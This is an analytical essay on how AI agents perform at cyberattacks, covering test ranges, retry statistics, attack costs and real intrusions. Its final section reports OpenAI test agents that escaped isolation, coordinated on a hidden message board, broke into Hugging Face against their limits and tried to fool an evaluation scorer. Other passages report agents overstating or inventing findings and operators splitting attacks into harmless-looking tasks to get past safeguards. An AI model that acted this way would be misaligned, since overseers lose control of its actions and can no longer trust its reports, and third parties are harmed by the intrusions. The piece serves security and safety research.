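Other models stalled at different points. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. On Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure there is weak evidence about its skill with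 industrial equipment.

More runs don't help if a model can't complete a step the attack requires, and on a network without such a step, one run may be enough. An attacker can't learn from the success rate on one network whether the next network will have such a step.

Runs can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 range runs in which the institute had given agents access to the open internet. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on a different model's progress. An attacker that can do this doesn't restart from the first stage, so the formula for independent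 runs underestimates its chance of success.

The lack of a defender is the biggest omission from the 83%. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and that models weren't penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts. Suppose half of all failed runs led a defender to end the campaign. Each run would then have a 30% chance of succeeding (s) and a 35% chance of ending the campaign (d), and the retry formula s/(s + d) gives the attacker at most a 46% chance of success, however many runs it makes. The 35% is hypothetical, because d can't be measured on a range without defenders.

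### A hardened network

AISI expected its next range, Zero Energy, to go unsolved for longer. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps and left out the planted weaknesses that had made the earlier ranges solvable. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the goal.

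AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault.

Repeated runs made little difference for either model. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests a true success rate of at least about 74%, so it would rarely need a second run. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are what one would expect if it had reached a step beyond its ability.

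Tries *within* a run mattered a great deal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra worked for 15.4 hours in its median run, getting through about 73 million tokens. During that time the model adapted by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing its own tools. A count of runs records all of this work as a single success and leaves out the failures along the way.

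The test was easier than its description in several ways. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without a login. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, AISI did not try human steering or specially built software around the models, and it calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

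The most important gap for the staged argument is that nobody was watching for attacks. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but Help Net Security reports that it had no security team and that neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he also warned that although such attacks would be detectable, detection helps only if defenders react in time.

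If the runs had been real attacks starting at six in the evening, half would have finished by about half past nine the next morning. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and would have finished before midnight. A security team working around the clock would have had hours to act, but one working office hours might have arrived after the attack was over.

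### Ranges with live defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on networks with and without an AI defender. Most of them work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in such tests. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. In the smaller tests, it had an hour to collect *flags*, hidden markers that prove it has captured a machine. In the larger ones, it tried to take full control of as many machines as it could.

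| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | None |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
| Military exercise with two organisations | Both organisations' networks, after about 48 hours over five sessions | None of 15 machines in about 7 hours |

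These results are much better for the defender than any from the undefended ranges. But the defender got its perfect score on 30 machines by blocking connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. At a real company, that would have halted the business as well as the attack, and the test did not penalize the defender for it.

A defender that protected only one machine did little on the larger network. The attacker still collected 18 to 21 flags because nine other web servers had the same flaw. On the six-machine network, a single defender cut the flags from six to four. The attacker had only two ways into that network, and it used the undefended one.

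The military exercise is the clearest case of a defender ending a campaign. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried to get back in for the next six hours, but every attempt failed.

However, the comparison favours the defender. The undefended attacker captured both organisations only in a 22-hour session, after an earlier session of about four hours had ended with three machines captured. The defended session stopped after seven hours. The defender also had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the network. When a much weaker model took over the defence, the attacker again captured nothing, even though that defender had put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts seem to have been mainly what stopped the attacker in that session.

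The defender lost on the company network. It changed passwords across the network and blocked the attacker's address after detecting 6,192 password guesses, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which let the attacker in. The fall from 11 captured machines to six is weak evidence that the defender helped, since one undefended session also ended at six after some machines crashed. The delay from four hours to twelve is stronger evidence, though it comes from a single session. Eight extra hours could matter a lot if someone comes to work in that time and can respond.

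The weaker model detected the attacker on this network in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. It still lost 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. It had left the important passwords unchanged, and it later locked itself out of its own machine. Faster detection did not reduce the losses because the model did not follow it with actions that ended the campaign.

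Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested parallel copies. On an undefended practice network with 27 flags, Opus 4.6 earned 14 whether it worked alone, could start helpers, or could start helpers that talked to one another. The count for the last arrangement excludes five flags for which it had found published solutions. With about eight hours and roughly one run per arrangement, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The result fits the expectation that copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places.

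Models often look up the answers in this kind of test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A real attacker isn't bound by a test's rules and can use an unintended route through a network. But real targets rarely have published solutions, so scores that include looked-up answers overstate what the model could do elsewhere.

AISI's incident report gives an unplanned measurement of how quickly its security staff responded to AI agents. The agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, but the security team did not receive the alert that exposed them until the morning of 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so nearly all of the roughly three-day delay came before anyone noticed. AISI blames the late detection partly on relying on general monitoring instead of monitoring designed for the test.

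### Counting tries before the first success

Range tests rarely record how many tries a model needed at each stage. Better counts come from studies of *prompt injection*, a different attack in which someone takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in text it will read. The AI is the target in these studies, and the attacker may be a person, so the counts are better evidence about retries in general than about AI attackers.

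LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which people tried to hijack an AI email assistant by sending it messages. Against three detectors, successful attackers needed about 89, 159 and 506 submissions on average, with a very wide spread. Attacks succeeded much sooner in AgentRedBench, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded there, 65% did so on the first try and 82% within two.

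Both sets of numbers leave out the targets that never fell. Suppose five of ten targets fall on the second try and the other five survive a thousand tries each. Successful attacks take two tries on average, which makes the defence look hopeless even though half the targets withstand every try.

Such an average can drop even when the defence improves. If five targets are breached on the second try and five on the 500th, the average is 251. If a better defence then protects the second five completely, the average drops to two, although the attacker is worse off. The contest's figures of 506 submissions for one detector and 89 for another therefore don't prove that the first was stronger. Showing that would also require the share of attackers who never got through.

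The targets in AgentRedBench seem to have differed in difficulty. If every try had the same 65% chance of working, about 88% of the successes would have come within two tries, but only 82% did. Of the attacks that failed at first but eventually worked, only about half worked on the second try, so attackers had already beaten the easier targets on the first.

A more useful measure is the share of *all* targets breached within a fixed number of tries. Anthropic published this measure for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using strong prompt injections assembled by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

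| Attempts | Success if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

Ten attempts succeeded almost as often as the simple formula predicts. A hundred attempts fell far short of the prediction because the cases that withstood the early attempts were harder than average. Retries still raised the attacker's chance of success thirteenfold, so a defender who looked only at the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would have badly underestimated the danger. The model is a year old and newer ones may resist better, but the percentages will probably change more than the shape of the curve.

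The strongest result for a defender comes from AgentShield, which plants decoys among an AI agent's tools to detect hijacking. In 1,728 attempts by adaptive attackers against agents built on commercial models, no attack succeeded undetected. This is evidence against the idea that an attacker who learns from failure must eventually get past any defence.

Even if every attempt was independent, zero undetected successes in 1,728 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 580. At that rate, an attacker with a thousand tries would have an 82% chance of at least one undetected success. If the attempts reused the same few ideas, the result would be weaker evidence, since a new idea might work much more often. The result also doesn't cover detected attacks, in which a hijacked agent may still do damage if nobody stops it in time.

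### What an attempt costs

The price of a run limits how many an attacker can make. In July 2026, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of the DeepSeek model for the price of one run of Opus. But on The Last Ones, the DeepSeek model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the leading models. The extra runs would add little if they all stopped at the same step.

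A model's average cost per success is the cost of a run divided by its success rate. In April, Bowley used this reasoning in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* to argue that a human was still better value. Bowley estimated that a Mythos Preview run on The Last Ones cost about $880, or roughly $2,900 to $3,500 per success at three successes in ten. A human expert at $125 to $190 an hour would need 14 hours, costing $1,750 to $2,625, and would be more reliable.

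The argument was reasonable at the time, but Bowley extrapolated the $880 from an older model's costs and assumed that the expert would succeed every time. AISI now estimates the human time at 20 hours, which raises the cost of the expert to between $2,500 and $3,800 and makes the two options roughly equal in cost.

By December, AI was clearly cheaper than human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy cost $168, and Help Net Security gives $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Since neither model failed a completed run, those are also roughly the costs per success. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys about an hour of an expert's time. At $168 each, the 89 attempts that the one-shot baseline needs for a 50% chance of success would cost about $15,000, which is little for a criminal group and trivial for a government.

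Token costs were also low in a test on a copy of a real system. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI ran several models against a test copy of its own research platform, with the same alarms as the working version. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a way to reach other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. The route took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. The whole two-week project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, but it also took considerable staff time because experienced engineers had to sort real problems from false ones.

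Each further try cost the agents almost nothing in tokens, but the repetition exposed them to detection. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

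## Intrusions by people using AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025, security companies and reporters have described several campaigns in which people gave AI agents a goal and left them to do most of the work. In each campaign, a person chose to attack, unlike in the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody keeps as complete a record of real intrusions as researchers have on a test range, where they choose the targets and see every failure.

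Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved each move into a more serious phase. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic doesn't report how much the campaign cost or how many agents it used.

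Anthropic, which supplied the AI, also acted as a defender here. The operators had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and had told Claude that they were testing security. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and closed the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. But an attacker who loses one model can often switch to another. Check Point, a security company, studied ten control panels for AI attack tools whose owners had left their databases exposed. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), a model's safeguards hindered only an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

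A campaign that Amazon discovered in early 2026 needed much less skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and got in by finding login pages open to the internet and trying commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. Amazon's total counts devices, and some organisations had several compromised. Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so we cannot calculate a success rate.

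By the autumn, some attackers were handing over whole intrusions to AI agents. Raphael Satter's Reuters article *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn, an open-source platform in which an AI model repeatedly reviews what it knows, takes one action and records the result. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the hacker through an exposed copy of Cairn. From 25 September the hacker set agents on online shops in four countries, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the AI use had cost about $5,000, or $50 per success, which is about $4 per site tried. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that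 the $5,000 is an estimate, not a confirmed bill.

Someone else used Cairn against organisations they had chosen. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports the findings of Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team. In August and September, one person or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups, and got into ten. The operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

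ARTEX, another open-source tool, appeared in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, used a single ARTEX control server against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person stepping in at decision points. CrowdStrike confirmed the group's activity inside nine of them. However, The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140, including cases where it had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had worked.

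In a case from October, an attacker divided the work among 44 AI agents, from finding weaknesses to writing up the results. The attacker's system checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that the investigators, from Trend Micro's security unit TrendAI, confirmed serious breaches at only some of these organisations and found no evidence of success at many. The agents had different jobs, so they were not 44 independent tries at the same stage.

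| Campaign | Tried | Breached | Duration | Agents and AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude (Anthropic) | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | Not given | Not given |
| Firewalls (AWS) | Not given | Over 600 devices | 38 days | At least two AI services, cost not given |
| Online shops through Cairn (Satter) | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | About three weeks | About $5,000, agents not given |
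| Chosen organisations through Cairn (Help Net Security) | At least 19 organisations | 10 | August and September 2026 | 25 operations, cost not given |
| Vapor Panda through ARTEX (Help Net Security) | Over 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 on a looser count | 11 days | One control server, cost not given |
| Mostly Japanese organisations (Mynavi News) | At least 19 organisations | Some | A short period in October 2026 | 44 agents, cost not given |

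### Any site, or one in particular

The hacker who attacked online shops succeeded at about 8% of the sites tried. At that rate, an attacker who tries 25 shops has an 89% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes are independent, but only an 8% chance of getting into a particular one.

The 8% already includes many retries. Successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours of probing, and TechRadar reports that the agents spent about as long on the sites where they failed. If so, they must have worked on about 55 sites at once to get through 1,200 in three weeks. Another day on the same sites would probably have produced far fewer intrusions than trying 1,200 new ones, because the agents had already had a day to find the easier flaws.

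The attacker that Amazon described also depended on having many targets, and moved on to easier ones when it met stronger defences. In its notes, it recorded repeated failures because the target had closed the relevant ports or fixed the flaw. At one organisation it broke into, it concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected" and that it had no way to exploit them. The attacker's failures did it little harm because it could always try another firewall, but it would have failed if it had needed those particular systems.

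Vapor Panda's success rate is between about 4% and 70%, depending on which of CrowdStrike's counts is used. The lower figure counts only the organisations where CrowdStrike saw what the group did after getting in. The higher figure may be closer to the true rate of successful entry, but it is based on weaker evidence. The two differ by a factor of about 15, so the campaign provides little evidence about how well most organisations' defences held.

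The Cairn campaign's success against chosen organisations is harder to explain by breadth alone. It got into ten of at least 19 (about 53%), more than six times the rate for online shops. The group behind Anthropic's case also chose its targets, and if "a handful" means three to six, its success rate was 10–20%. So an organisation can't count on being safe just because an attacker has to choose it.

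Part of the difference may come from preparation. Unit 42 found that one task began with the addresses of a supplier's remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several of its sites, which somebody must have collected beforehand. Vapor Panda's operator gave its agents a list of accounts and keys taken from a Greek government mail server in 2022, and the keys still worked four years later. Such material can get an attacker past the early stages at a particular target, but someone has to obtain it first. The defender could also have made the stolen keys useless by replacing them.

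Large organisations also have many systems, and the attackers often needed to get into only one. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). One of the online-shop hacker's victims, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the breached site carried only product support information. In the chosen-organisation campaign, the agents gained some much more serious access, including to the records of more than a million members of an American teachers' union. Even so, getting into *some* system at a chosen organisation is much easier than getting into the one system that controls, say, its payments or its AI training.

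An attacker who compromises one supplier can gain a route to many of its customers. A Chinese-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that holds copies of other companies' data. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the group then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customer organisations. The FBI's warning says the compromise gave access to that many, so it is unclear how many sign-ins succeeded. All of those customers shared the same weak point, however different their own defences were.

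### From getting in to getting something

Attackers often want more than a break-in. In one campaign that Check Point studied, an attacker trying to steal cryptocurrency set 292 objectives for AI agents and then left them alone. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 per objective, and reported 230 findings, some of them serious, but the attacker earned nothing. In some cases the agents mistook a successful reply from a website's software for proof that they had stolen money.

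Anthropic noticed the same problem a year earlier. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. An attacker loses time when its agents stop after wrongly reporting success, and agents that share false findings can mislead one another.

Skill at the later stages still varies widely. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who gave the agents vague instructions and let Claude fill in the gaps, from researching exposed services to writing code to exploit them. Unit 42, however, found that Cairn's agents relied on familiar flaws, such as weak passwords and old software. It judged that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity.

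Fagerland was more impressed. At one large company, the online-shop hacker's agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported using a subtle flaw in the panel to run commands on the server. A less persistent attacker might have stopped at the main application. Retries can thus help against a single target when they open new routes.

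### What happens after a failure

AI agents can now change their approach without waiting for a person. CrowdStrike, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), found that Vapor Panda's agents pursued several routes in parallel and switched to others when one failed. In January and February, Amazon's attacker got accurate commands from AI services but struggled when conditions differed from the plan and could not fix attacks that failed. The two attackers differed in skill as well as tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

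The most detailed account of an AI attacker learning from failure comes from Dream, an Israeli security vendor that sells AI defences to governments. In July 2026 its researchers recovered the working files of a system that had attacked government bodies in Asia. *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, a TechRadar opinion piece by one of Dream's vice presidents, describes twelve waves of attack in about four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The system gave each discovery a confidence score and used the scores to choose its next move. When a route failed, it began a "Learning Cycle": it searched for techniques that suited the target's software, then tried again. It took control of 85 government employees' accounts and used 84 of them to get further into the government's shared login system.

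Twelve waves in four days averages one every eight hours. Lockheed Martin's team had a day between the first two attempts in 2009. A team that took a day to respond to Dream's attacker would have faced about three more waves by then.

Dream's account does not show that later waves worked better than earlier ones, because it gives no success rates for individual waves. The attacker also did not have to learn anything very difficult. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck points out that familiar security failures opened every confirmed route. For example, some passwords came from employees' ID numbers.

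Attackers can also respond to failure by changing models. In the Cairn campaign against chosen organisations, the attackers appear to have started with DeepSeek V4 Flash and switched to the stronger V4 Pro for targets that Flash had failed to breach. Switching to a stronger model should help more than rerunning the same one, but Unit 42's figures do not show how often Pro succeeded where Flash had failed.

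Cost does little to discourage such attempts. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the price AISI gave in July for running DeepSeek V4-Pro, that would cost about $17, though Vapor Panda may have used another version or run the model on its own computers. Some attackers don't pay at all. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign, detected by Amazon, in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to run agents that searched for more keys.

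### How long defenders have

*Breakout time* is the time an intruder takes to spread from the first machine it controls to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. The average includes intruders who did not use AI agents, so it is a baseline and not a measure of what agents can do.

Some AI-assisted intrusions have been much faster. Microsoft saw an ARTEX agent go from searching for leaked passwords on the code-sharing site GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. Google reported that attackers in one case went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. In several intrusions, Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Companies chose to publish these cases, so the typical intrusion is probably slower.

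Speed also lets an attacker do more before anyone reacts. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told CyberScoop that hackers working by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At those rates, an attacker could issue about 19 commands by hand in 29 minutes, or 725 with ARTEX. Many commands only gather information, so 725 commands are not 725 tries at a stage, but the attacker still has far more room for errors and second attempts.

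Other stages still take days. In an attack on educational institutions described by the security company Kaspersky, people broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an AI-directed program, which secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes. It spent about five hours mapping the network and, a few days later, took less than an hour to spread to other machines and copy a database. The timed phases add up to about six hours, but three to four days passed between the program's installation and the capture of the administrators' accounts. A defender who noticed the original break-in would have had more than two weeks to respond.

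The agents' speed can also make them easier to detect. *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, from iTnews, reports that Google recorded one ARTEX sequence of 27 events in 23 seconds. A person issuing 40 commands an hour would take about 40 minutes to issue 27. The FBI says ARTEX's traffic is noisy enough to trigger alerts, but warns that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. The NCSC's Peter Haigh gave a similar warning about the Zero Energy results.

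An attacker could hide these bursts by slowing its agents to a human pace, but it would then lose most of the advantage in the 29-minute comparison. It can more easily disguise where the activity comes from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX users can vary their internet addresses and other traces to get past simple blocking rules. CrowdStrike has published names that ARTEX leaves in commands and folders, which helps defenders recognise unmodified copies. But researchers had counted more than 130 variants by late November, and anyone who modifies the tool can change those names.

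Meyers says organisations can still detect and stop these attacks if they can see enough of their own systems and monitor them around the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. CrowdStrike sells such monitoring, but the attackers' behaviour gives its claim some support. Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's detection software.

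### What the published cases leave out

Researchers often learn of these campaigns because the attackers were careless. The attacker Amazon reported on left plans and victims' data on an open server, and Fagerland watched the online-shop hacker through an exposed control panel. Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, but only ten exposed their full databases. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 exposed consoles, perhaps 815 of them distinct deployments. Some may belong to legitimate testers. Even so, the published campaigns are probably a small sample that overrepresents careless attackers, and careful attackers may be better at avoiding detection.

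Missing cases could make the success rates too low or too high. Breaches in which an intruder copies files and leaves unnoticed are not counted, which lowers the rates, and campaigns that get into nothing may never be reported, which raises them. Some counts also depend on the agents' own logs, and agents sometimes record successes that did not happen.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell security products or AI models and benefit from public concern about AI attacks. Anthropic ends its report by urging defenders to adopt AI, and Dream's vice president makes a similar case. This is a reason to prefer counts that outsiders have checked. Reuters identified victims in the online-shop campaign by reviewing the hacker's activity itself, and several companies acknowledged an incident. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Vendors sometimes publish findings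 that make the threat look smaller, as Unit 42 did when it concluded that patching and better password management still work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

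Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The fear was reasonable, since CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) had found that groups linked to China were exploiting critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration. Because so many sites ran the same software, an attack that worked on one might have worked on millions. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) records that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

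By 26 October, attackers had used the flaws to break into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The early fixes and restrictions may have prevented something much worse, though some break-ins in those first five days could also have gone unnoticed.

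## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did this without being told to, while looking for a way to cheat on exercises OpenAI had set them from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The case is closer than any test range to the situation the staged argument addresses, because the agents worked in parallel for days, shared what they learned, and faced real security teams at two companies.

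Most of the record comes from the companies involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, and a detailed timeline followed on 27 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes that timeline at length. OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

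OpenAI could redact the report, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of the alarms inside OpenAI comes only from OpenAI. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the report complained that its scope was far too narrow, and one argued that such an investigation should not be called independent.

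### How separate runs became one attacker

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages to all of them. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

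So at most about 6% of the agents used the message board. Those that did had usually failed at their tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

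Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, as the software experiments showed, but these agents reduced the overlap by dividing up the work. One agent with a large budget complained of duplicated effort and started coordinating. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents often specialised in separate "lanes".

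Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Such a failure did almost no harm to the campaign as a whole. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Amodei was referring to this behaviour when he warned of agents sacrificing themselves for the group.

Dividing the work among many agents did not correct a mistake that nearly all of them shared. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's own summary of the findings (2026), the agents had a method for getting the right answer to any ExploitGym task. They didn't rely on it because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead,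 hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the check worked.

### What one agent found, the others used

On the morning of 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including working credentials. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time, and an agent running GPT-5.6 did the same on a different server.

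Methods that worked thus spread among hundreds of agents within hours, and between two models. The agents' willingness to take part spread as quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. At least one declined, calling the attack malicious, but when the agents are copies of one model, a single refusal does little to stop an attack if the others are inclined to join.

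The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the credential that gave access to several clusters to 22:43 UTC on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command.

The agents also kept their progress when individual runs ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that an unexpected outside process killed them than that they all ran out of budget together. The remaining agents still joined Hugging Face's internal network that evening and copied private source code after midnight. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents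 had left in the package server and used them to regain administrator access there without having to repeat the earlier agents' work.

### How long OpenAI's repairs lasted

OpenAI had repaired the package server once before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 5 and 6 July it took down a version that agents had taken over, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they had used and revoked a shared credential. The rebuild also erased an earlier message board. On 6 July three attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed. Another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server had come online.

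In the moving-target models, a reset returns the attacker to its starting odds. Erasing the server did this only in part, because it left the habits stored in the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when earlier agents were using the old board and reaching the internet, and it found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. New agents set up another board on the first day they had internet access.

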